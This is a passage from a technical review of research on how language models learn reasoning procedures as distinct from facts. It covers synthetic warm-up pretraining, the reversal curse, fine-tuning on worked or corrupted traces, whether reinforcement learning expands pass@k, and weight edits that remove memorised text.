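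The two groups' results on real data agree only in part. Lee and colleagues found that resetting attention did the most damage for both web text and code, and that keeping the feed-forward layers made the model worse on web text. Jiang and colleagues also found attention more useful for pure code, but for natural language they got more from the feed-forward layers. Keeping only those layers let a model match the ordinary one with 42% of the web text instead of 55%. This result is puzzling because many researchers believe that feed-forward layers store facts, and the warm-up contained none. The warm-up may prepare those layers to store facts more efficiently, in which case part of the perplexity gain would come from learning facts better.

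### What lasts after ordinary training

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested whether the effects of a warm-up survive later training on text. They used the stack task, in which each sequence lists additions to the stack and removals from it, and ends with the items that remain. After this warm-up, they trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 2.7 billion and 7.2 billion tokens of educational text, respectively. The warm-up used about 1% as many tokens as the text. Finally, they fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several linked facts, all of which appear in accompanying passages.

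The warm-up gave no lasting gain in perplexity, which was about the same as without it for the smaller model and slightly worse for the larger one. Yet it raised the smaller model's score on the question set MuSiQue from 38.1 to 42.0 out of 100, as measured by the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The smaller model also gained 2.2 and 0.9 points on two similar sets, but the larger model showed no gain on the second of these. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of the smaller model saved at successive points during its training on text, the copy with the warm-up did better at every point.

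The warm-up helped in all three sets with questions that require a chain of dependent steps. To name the mother of a film's director, for example, a model has to find the director first and then that person's mother. The warm-up did not consistently help with questions that compare two independent facts, such as which of two films came out first. The stack data helped most before training on text, less in the middle of it, and not at all afterwards, even at the best of three learning rates.

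These models were small, and two larger studies from autumn 2026 disagree about whether warm-ups are worthwhile. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that a warm-up never beat ordinary text when both used the same total compute. The experiments covered brackets, neural cellular automata, code and reference material, and included a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. Adding a warm-up on top of the full text budget helped models trained on little text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens.

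*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens of text. At 3 billion parameters, the warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens. Warm-ups usually use far fewer tokens than that, so counting those tokens is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The random values from which training begins are a more plausible cause, because *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* found that earlier gains depended on how researchers chose them. Some of the published benefit may have come from comparing a warmed-up model with a poorly initialised one.

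*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* also found that models forget what they learned in the warm-up. This can be consistent with the lasting gains on linked questions, because a model may lose the ability to continue a string of brackets after that ability has already changed what it learned from text. Since models forget the warm-up, any lasting benefit has to be measured on ordinary tasks.

### A head start, a skill or a habit of thought?

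These gains seem to come mostly from how the warm-up arranges the parameters, rather than from a change in their overall size. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the warmed-up values within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Nearly all of the benefit disappeared, except in sorting, where some remained. Lee and colleagues ran a similar check on a model with 400 million parameters. Its perplexity on web text was 17.83 without a warm-up and 16.32 after a warm-up on the automata. Random parameters that matched only the simple statistics of the warmed-up ones gave 17.77, and a hand-designed starting point that imitates the attention of trained models gave 17.81.

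The warm-up's benefit depends on the exact arrangement of parameters it produces, not just on making attention more selective, so that each token draws on a few others instead of many. When Jiang and colleagues forced a model without a warm-up to have equally selective attention, it did much worse than the warmed-up model. The benefit also depends on the rule in the warm-up data. It disappeared when they shuffled the symbols within the warm-up sequences, which removed the rule but kept the same symbols at the same frequencies.

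These controls rule out only crude kinds of head start. Attention that is good at finding earlier tokens is both a skill and a starting point that speeds up training on text. Most of the evidence suggests that the skill is lookup. Lee and colleagues counted attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and focus on the token that followed it. If "A B" appeared earlier and the model has just read "A" again, such a head helps it predict "B". Models trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained models, but this is weak evidence because ordinary text also teaches models to form them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* gives stronger support. Its gains came from warm-up tasks that improved retrieval over long distances, and it found no consistent evidence for the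 older theory that brackets prepare a model for grammar.

Lookup does not explain everything that Shinnick and colleagues found. They replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, and kept the lists of additions and removals the same. Models warmed up on the queue did worse at linked questions than models with no warm-up, probably because a queue requires less tracking. After five additions and two removals, a queue always holds the last three items added, whenever the removals happened, so a model only has to count. A stack's contents depend on the order of additions and removals. For example, adding A and B, removing one item and then adding C leaves A and C. If the removal comes after all three additions, A and B remain.

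Following a changing state and looking up one item after another are procedures, since they work on symbols and names that the model has never seen. This is evidence that a model can learn a reusable procedure without the facts it will later apply it to. The experiments don't show whether models learn reasoning habits. The warm-up sequences are all correct by construction, so they contain no mistakes to notice or steps to retract, and none of the experiments measured whether the models check their work. The data also contain no competing claims, so they give the model no practice in weighing evidence.

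### Reasoning as a path on a graph

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) propose that whether a model learns to reason in steps depends on a structural property of the data, namely how much of the preceding text the model needs to predict the next token. In their account, a model learns to work step by step if a few recent tokens are enough. If it needs most of the preceding text, it relies on statistical pattern recognition, matching the whole input to similar inputs from training.

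They describe the first kind of data with a de Bruijn graph. The graph has a node for every possible sequence of c tokens, and an edge for every token that can come next. With the two tokens 0 and 1 and c = 2, the nodes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. From 01, adding a 1 leads to 11 and adding a 0 leads to 10, because only the last two tokens count. The sequence 00110 is then the path

00 → 01 → 11 → 10.

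A reasoning trace has de Bruijn structure if its last c tokens determine which tokens may follow. With V tokens, the graph has V^c nodes and at most V^(c+1) edges, here four and eight. Leaving out edges that would create cycles ensures that every trace reaches an answer.

This structure matters because a graph can have far more paths than edges. Suppose a problem has 21 stages with two possible states each, and every state leads to both states of the next stage. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, paths, but only 20 × 4 = 80 edges. A model that has learned all 80 edges can follow any of the paths, including those it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that if training examples are random paths, the expected number needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is

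P_ε ≤ |E| / ε,

where |E| is the number of edges, and a path counts as covered once each of its edges has appeared in some example. The reason is simple. As long as more than a fraction ε of the paths remain uncovered, the next example has a chance greater than ε of containing a new edge, and that can happen at most |E| times. In the example, 80 / 0.05 = 1,600 training paths are enough on average to cover 95% of the 2.1 million.

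Small transformers, the type of network used in language models, behaved much as the theorem predicts. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of edges, and some learned over 95% of the paths after seeing one path in a hundred billion.

Nadgir and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. In one version of the training data, the trace gave the new equation after every operation, so once it reached 2x = 20, the model no longer needed the earlier lines. In another version, the trace listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", so the model needed all of them to find x. The model that wrote out every equation solved 97% of the problems, while the one that wrote only the operations solved 59%, hardly more than the 56% solved by a model that gave the answer straight away.

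A task about stories gave a similar result and ruled out the length of the trace as the explanation. The model had to infer where a character would look for an object that someone had moved while the character was away. It was right 87% of the time when it wrote down everyone's beliefs after each event, but 44% of the time when it retold the events at similar length without writing down the full state.

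When the researchers replaced some of the models' operations with random ones, which a careful solver could undo, the model that wrote out every equation did worse than the one that wrote none. It also tended to carry a mistake in one equation into the next. The model that wrote no intermediate equations often reached the right answer despite wrong steps, and this happened in 17% of its correct answers even without the replacements. So the data that best taught the procedure did not teach the model to recover from errors, and the other model held up better because its answers depended little on its stated reasoning.

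It is less clear how far the account applies to the large models people use. Nadgir and colleagues let Qwen3-14B, a model with about 14 billion parameters, see only the question and its own most recent tokens while it reasoned. With a window of 70 tokens, it kept 75% of its normal accuracy on GSM8K, although correct solutions averaged nearly 1,000 tokens or more. When it saw 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved no problems. The result with recent tokens shows that the model can do much of its reasoning from local context, but not that local structure in the training data caused this. The random tokens were also a weak control, because a model that can't see its last few words can hardly finish a sentence.

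The stack task also fits the theory poorly. Its sequences show the stack's contents only at the end, so the model must take in all the operations at once, which should favour pattern recognition. Yet this was the warm-up that helped with chains of linked facts. The two findings may be compatible, since one concerns the steps a model writes down and the other concerns its internal processing before it writes anything. Shinnick and colleagues could have tested this by also showing the stack's contents after every operation, but did not.

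The theory also leaves part of how models learn procedures unexplained. It assumes that a model has to see each edge, so a model that reasons step by step could be one that has memorised many small transitions and joins them in new orders. In an experiment that supports this reading, Nadgir and colleagues disguised the tokens with a fixed code that differed between blocks of the sequence. The underlying graph stayed the same, but the models needed more examples, roughly as if each block had its own edges. They had learned the visible transitions rather than the simpler underlying rule. Learning to subtract 13 from both sides of an equation is useful only if the model can do the same with numbers that were not in the training data, and counting edges does not explain how it learns to do that.

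## Fine-tuning on facts and fine-tuning on worked reasoning

A warm-up on brackets or automata comes before a model is trained on any text. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, so researchers can add a few new statements, or a few thousand worked solutions, and test what each addition enables the model to do. A model fine-tuned on new statements can often answer only questions worded much like them. Fine-tuning on worked solutions can improve its performance on problems that were not in the training data, sometimes even when the solutions are wrong. Researchers disagree about how far that improvement extends, and about whether reinforcement learning adds any reasoning ability that the model lacked.

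### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models that learn "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" often cannot answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", although anyone who learned that fact could. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 model, on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", and gave each fact in 30 wordings.

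For facts that the training text stated with the description first, the largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when a question described a person, such as a composer, and asked for the name. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts stated with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time when asked in the same order and 0.0% in reverse, where the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Training on other facts stated in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible, did not help.

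GPT-4 could easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contained "A is B". It had a procedure for reversing a statement but could not apply it to a fact stored in its parameters. The same gap appeared with real people, where GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This second experiment is less controlled, because outsiders do not know how often each order occurs in GPT-4's training text. But Grosse and colleagues' influence scores, which fell almost to zero when a text had its key phrases in reverse order, suggest that the problem also affects pretraining.

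The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama, which learns by predicting the next token, scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact in the reversed copies. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversed questions.

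Models fine-tuned on facts fail at more than reversal. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries, a capital for each, and an animal that each capital is famous for. They fine-tuned three models on one of two versions of these facts. The first stated them directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The second only implied them, so the model had to work out the connection. For example, a passage might say that Copperton is green, that two other cities are red and blue, and that the capital of Andoria is green.

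| Type of question | After direct statements | After indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 95–100% |
| The same, with four options | 43–58% | 99–100% |
| Reverse: which city is famous for its lion? | 36–53% | 93–98% |
| Two steps: which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 35–39% | 81–93% |

Models trained on direct statements answered direct questions perfectly but often failed when the same facts came as multiple-choice options. They also gave "Copperton" almost exactly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned which words occur together, which is enough to predict the training text. It is not enough to predict the indirect text, and models trained on that text learned facts they could use in further reasoning. When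 trained on direct statements, a model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion.

The test used only 20 pairs of facts, and reversal failed only partly, unlike in GPT-3. These experiments include no models later than 2024, so they don't show how current ones behave. A model that writes a reasoning trace might name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, which would work around the weakness without removing it.

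### Habits that let a model improve

A model trained on worked reasoning can learn something other than facts. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why reinforcement learning greatly improves some models and barely helps others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number, because success depends more on problem-solving than on mathematical knowledge.

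Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32. A player might try 30 + 4 − 3, compare the result, 31, with the target (verification), and abandon the attempt (backtracking). The player might then work backwards from 32 (backward chaining) and notice that it equals 8 × 4. Making 8 from 25, 30 and 3 is now a subgoal, and setting subgoals is the fourth habit in the study. Since 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, the solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

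Gandhi and colleagues gave the same reinforcement learning to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Qwen had already shown all four habits much more often than Llama before this training, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a habit that never appears in a successful attempt.

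To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With examples of backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Two control sets contained no reasoning, only an empty trace or one filled with placeholder tokens to the same length. They left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra room to write was not enough. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, which were apparently less useful in this game.

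Llama did just as well after training on a set of solutions with only wrong answers as it did after training on correct solutions. It could not have learned correct Countdown answers from the wrong ones, so the benefit must have come from the way the solutions were worked. But a solution that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many correct calculations, so the result does not show that the accuracy of individual steps is irrelevant.

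All these examples came from Countdown, the game the researchers used as the test. To see whether models could learn the habits from other material, Gandhi and colleagues turned to OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages in which backtracking and verification were rare. They selected one set of documents that showed the four habits and, for comparison, another that showed almost none. They had a larger Qwen model rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, with 8.3 million tokens in each set. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on the first set followed by reinforcement learning on Countdown, but improved little when the same training used the second set.

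This experiment gives better evidence than the earlier ones that a reasoning habit can carry over, because the documents were general mathematics rather than solutions to the game. The second set controls for the format, the amount of text and any influence of Qwen's writing style. However, pages with more checking and backtracking may also discuss harder problems, and the second set does not control for that. Llama still needed practice at Countdown to benefit, so the habits improved its ability to learn the game. The experiment does not show whether they would help with a task that Llama had not practised, and it used only one game and small models.

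### Correct steps or connected steps?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether a model needs correct reasoning traces or only well-ordered ones. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics and coding traces from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Fine-tuning that changed fewer than 5% of the parameters worked about as well.

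So few examples can hardly have taught the model much new mathematics, but they did teach it to write long traces in which it questions its steps and tries alternatives. In a separate comparison, training on conventional short solutions lowered the model's score on MATH500, an easier set of problems, from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces raised it to 89.2%.

Li and colleagues then took 4,618 correct mathematical traces from another reasoning model, damaged them in various ways, and fine-tuned the same model on each damaged version. The table shows average scores on four sets of mathematics problems. The paper reports the score without fine-tuning as 56.7% in one place and 54.2% in another, and only the second figure is consistent with the four individual scores.

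| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final solution | 49.5% |
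| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Small differences in this table mean little. A single AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points, and removing a fifth of the phrases hurt performance slightly more than removing all of them. But shuffling every step lowered the average by about 10 points, which erased most of the benefit of fine-tuning, even though the steps themselves stayed the same. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the phrases that go with checking but not the habit of checking. More than 92% of its answers began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

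Fine-tuning on traces full of false sums did not teach the model false arithmetic, at least when 30% of the digits were still correct. The model kept the arithmetic it had and learned a new way of using it. When all the digits were random, however, it did far worse than with no fine-tuning, perhaps because it learned that any number was acceptable.

The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", overstates the results. In most of the tests of content, the researchers changed digits, final answers or a few phrases but left the algebra and the topic of each step unchanged. Replacing steps with steps from other problems changed content as well as structure, since a step about counting could end up in a geometry solution. The experiments show that models can learn a reasoning habit from examples with many local errors, as long as the steps follow from one another.

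### Gains that stay with one dataset

A study of questions about time found almost no transfer. Researchers commonly divide such questions into arithmetic, such as finding the date 45 days after 3 March, and semantics, such as working out which of two events came first. If each is a single ability, a model that improves on one set of date calculations should also improve on another. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (2026) with two benchmarks, Test of Time and TRAM, each with an arithmetic and a semantic part. They used reinforcement learning to train six models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of the four parts.

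On new questions from the part used in training, average accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. On the other benchmark's questions meant to test the same ability, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.1. The one clear exception was within a single benchmark, where training on TRAM's arithmetic questions raised accuracy on its semantic questions by 11.1 points. The researchers read the answers and found that this gain was largely due to format. Both parts require the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the models had learned to give that letter in a form the scoring program could read.

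The result could mean that the models learned narrow tricks, or that the two benchmarks did not test a common ability. Abbood and colleagues favour the second explanation. They had GPT-4o rate every question for 18 kinds of demand, such as calculation, logic and everyday knowledge. Among 8,530 training questions, calculation was the single greatest demand in only 15 and logic in only one. They then trained the models on several selections of these questions, including some chosen for their calculation or logic. Every selection mainly improved the models on questions that depend on knowledge or understanding the text.

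The researchers also trained the models on 428 difficult calculation and logic questions unrelated to time. The models improved on questions that demand these skills, but their average accuracy on the questions about time fell by only 0.06 points. Better reasoning may not help a model that doesn't know how long things usually take. This explanation relies on ratings from a language model, although a second model's ratings largely reproduced the pattern.

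Abbood and colleagues note that gains from the same training method transfer from one mathematical benchmark to another, so their result does not show that fine-tuning fails in general. A larger, 32-billion-parameter model also gained 3.7 points on one benchmark's date calculations after training on the other's, though the results followed no consistent pattern. The study shows that two sets of questions can have the same label without sharing a reasoning pattern. To establish transfer, researchers have to test the trained model on the second set and check that it has not merely learned how to format its answers.

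### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Since reinforcement learning can only strengthen what already appears in a model's successful attempts, it may do no more than make existing reasoning more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

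pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, pass@1 is 1% but pass@256 is 92%. Since nobody knows p, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use the estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

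The choice of measure matters here because training can raise a model's score on one attempt while lowering its score over many. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves the first 80% of the time and the second never. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 40%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. Training has made the model more reliable on the first problem but unable to solve the second. If training instead taught it to solve a problem it could never solve before, pass@k would rise on that problem for any k.

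Yue and colleagues found the first pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The pattern held for larger models and for coding and visual problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before reinforcement learning and 19 afterwards, all among the original 23. By contrast, distillation, which fine-tunes a model on traces from a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning only makes a model find its existing solutions more often.

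Part of the explanation is that training uses few attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues used eight in their own training runs. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each attempt's score with the group average, so a group of eight failures provides no training signal. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but not to the level of the untrained model.

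With hundreds of attempts, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one sound solution for five of six AIME problems that the untrained model rarely solved. But one solution that they print as correct shows how hard it is to judge soundness. The problem gives the numbers of residents who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. The untrained model wrote down a suitable equation, made a mistake, noticed that its answer was negative, and tried two more approaches. It finally got the right answer, 73, because two errors cancelled out. It had added up one set of numbers to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another to 805 instead of 905.

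That solution supports part of the argument because the model checked its work and backtracked without having had any reinforcement learning. But one correct answer in hundreds of attempts is weak evidence of a dependable ability, and even a correct, well-argued attempt could come from memory if the training data contained the problem.

Several studies from 2026 report that reinforcement learning can do more, but many of them compare their new method only with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) taught models several ways of solving problems before reinforcement learning, and average pass@64 rose from 44.2% to 48.1%. In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that the original model sets a limit, but they also report a higher pass@k than with ordinary reinforcement learning.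 Their method first trains the model only to make its wrong attempts less likely, regardless of the question. After 20 steps of this, the model reflected on its work 6.5 times as often. Since the wrong attempts did not teach reflection, the model probably already had the habit. Neither result shows that a model can solve problems that it could not solve before.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) challenges the limit. It describes a target solution that a small model produced only about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed, but frequent rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. This is a large practical gain, but a solution with a probability of 0.5% already has a pass@256 of about 72%, so by the measure of Yue and colleagues it was within the model's reach before training. Stronger evidence for novelty is that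 the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from the one the researchers had in mind.

The clearest exception comes from tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. Yue and colleagues had suggested that such tasks might allow models to go beyond their starting point. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that they do. The trained models kept outperforming the originals as the number of attempts grew. This held for three training algorithms and several kinds of model, on tasks that included a grid game and multi-step coding. The limit in the earlier work therefore seems specific to training in which the model writes one answer and receives one score.

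Combining known skills may be another way past the limit. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems composed from simpler ones and reports higher pass@k at several model sizes. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. Suppose the task is to reverse a word and then move each letter one place along the alphabet. If the model sometimes does both correctly, training makes it succeed more often. If it can do each part separately but almost never both in sequence, it has to learn to combine them. If it cannot reverse a word, it has to learn that first. Qu proposes measuring these conditions before training, and has explored this with artificial tasks on three small models.

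This account fits most of the evidence, including the difference between Qwen and Llama at Countdown. It also explains why a low limit on pass@k would not settle the question about reasoning habits. A model that checks its work in one attempt out of 200 does not have the habit of checking, but it gains that habit if training makes it check nearly every time, even though it could already produce every step.

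### New numbers, new tasks and new domains

Transfer to new numbers and new problems of a familiar kind is well established. After Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, its pass@1 on MATH500, a separate benchmark, rose from 34.5% to 76.3%. Some of that gain again comes from format, because untrained models often write answers that a program cannot read. Format cannot explain Li and colleagues' improvements, since their model could already follow instructions and scored 84.8% on MATH500 before they trained it further.

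The evidence for new tasks is more limited and conditional. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, the web documents helped Llama with a game they did not teach, but only after Llama had practiced the game. The questions about time gave a negative result, but it is less informative because the benchmarks did not clearly require the same method.

Transfer to other domains remains largely unproven. Li and colleagues tested their models on tasks other than the mathematics and coding used in fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 74.1% to 73.0%. With the same number of traces from the other reasoning model, it rose from 74.1% to 78.4%. Scores on school science questions hardly changed with either set. On school mathematics in several languages, the score fell from 42.3% to about 33% with both sets,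 so the model's improvement in mathematics did not extend across languages. The MMLU gain from the second set could reflect a reasoning habit, a better answer format or easier recall. To tell these apart, researchers would have to teach a model a habit such as checking its work, using only mathematics, then measure how often it checks its work in law or medicine and whether it catches real mistakes there.

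## Where facts and reasoning sit inside the network

Researchers cannot tell a reasoning habit from easier recall by test scores alone, so some examine the model's weights (the parameters that connect one layer to the next) and the activity those weights produce. If facts and reasoning patterns depend on different weights, removing the weights that facts depend on should destroy recall and leave reasoning intact. A 2025 experiment came close to this result, but the model also lost much of its arithmetic ability.

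### Removing the weights behind memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used loss curvature to choose which weights to remove. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of small changes to many weights. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, a small change to the weights that hold it can ruin the recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high. Earlier work therefore linked memorisation with high curvature.

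Averaging over many passages reverses the pattern. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 passages, and one direction in its weights serves a single memorised passage. The curvature in that direction is 50 for the memorised passage and 0 for the other 999, an average of 0.05. Another direction serves something used in every passage, such as grammar. Its curvature is 1 for each passage, so its average is also 1, which is 20 times as high. Average curvature is therefore higher for weights that serve many inputs than for weights that serve one item.

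To estimate the averages, Merullo and colleagues used a simpler version of the approximation that makes influence functions practical. It treats the weights W of a layer as connections between incoming patterns of activity, vⱼ, and outgoing patterns, uᵢ. The strength of a connection is

Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. Here μⱼ is the average squared strength of the incoming pattern over about 20 million tokens of text, and λᵢ is the average squared strength of the error signal along the outgoing pattern. The researchers ranked the connections by curvature, kept the highest until they made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the 32 feed-forward layers of OLMo 2 7B and did not train the model again afterwards.

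An image classifier provided a clean test of the idea, because the researchers had given 10% of its training images random labels, which it could only memorise. After a similar edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Language models have no sharp boundary between what they memorise and what they infer, so the researchers tested the edited OLMo model on many kinds of task.

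| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training passages exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing memorised quotations exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Arithmetic with several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| The same trivia with the relevant article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
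| Science questions with the relevant fact | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Logical deduction about seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |

The two trivia rows are the best evidence that the edit removed facts rather than the ability to answer questions. Having the article did not help the unedited model, but it raised the edited model's score by 7 points. Across the main comparisons, the edited model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source, 74% to 86% on facts from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

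The gains above 100% are weak evidence that the edit improved reasoning. Merullo and colleagues illustrate them with the expression "False or not (True) and False", which the edited model correctly evaluates as false and the original does not. But the edited model's trace contains two mistakes. It puts the brackets in the wrong place, then evaluates "False or not (True)", which is false, as true.

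The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Curvature may contribute less to the edit's success than the theory suggests. A cruder edit, which drops the weakest components of a weight matrix without measuring curvature, left 17.5% of the quotations intact, compared with 16.1% for the curvature edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a model with about 1 billion parameters, where the cruder edit left 39.6% intact and the curvature edit left 27.7%.

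### Why arithmetic suffers along with facts

The edit damaged the model's arithmetic while its logic survived, although arithmetic also looks like a procedure. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model still planned the solution correctly, writing the same reasoning trace as the original and finding 80 and 160 sheep, but it then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

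General damage to the model is a poor explanation. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with an existing method that uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove. That method raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, but the model still solved 61.0% of the GSM8K problems.

The model may have memorised its sums. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a model with 7 billion parameters could easily store the sum of each. Any one sum is rare in ordinary text, so the weights that store it would have low average curvature, like those for a rare fact.

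The removed weights might instead have carried out a real procedure that the model uses only when a text contains a calculation. Merullo and colleagues cite one study in which models added numbers by a method resembling trigonometry, and another in which models used a set of narrow rules of thumb. They accept that they cannot tell from their results which of these possibilities is correct. Ruis and colleagues' influence scores for arithmetic are some evidence against a memorised table, but they came from a different model.

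The ambiguity arises because the edit ranks a connection highly if its incoming pattern is strong across the sample of text. This can happen because the pattern belongs to a general method or because its subject comes up often. The edit changed accuracy by only a few points for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. (The frequency ranking is rough, since it came from an older OLMo model with different training data.) Common facts survived the edit much as general procedures did, so the edit could well remove a rare procedure. One could test this by training two models on text that differs only in how much arithmetic it contains. If arithmetic survived the edit in the model that had seen more of it, the edit would be sorting weights by frequency of use.

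Removing weights can show that a particular model needs them for a task, but another model may do the same task with different weights. The edited model might also recover what it lost, since Merullo and colleagues warn that memorised text tends to resurface after further training. It is also hard to tell why logical reasoning survived, because it may depend on the attention layers or the 29 feed-forward layers that the edit left alone. Still, the loss of arithmetic suggests that stripping facts out of a finished model to build a "cognitive core" may remove useful skills too.

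### Do knowledge and reasoning look different from layer to layer?

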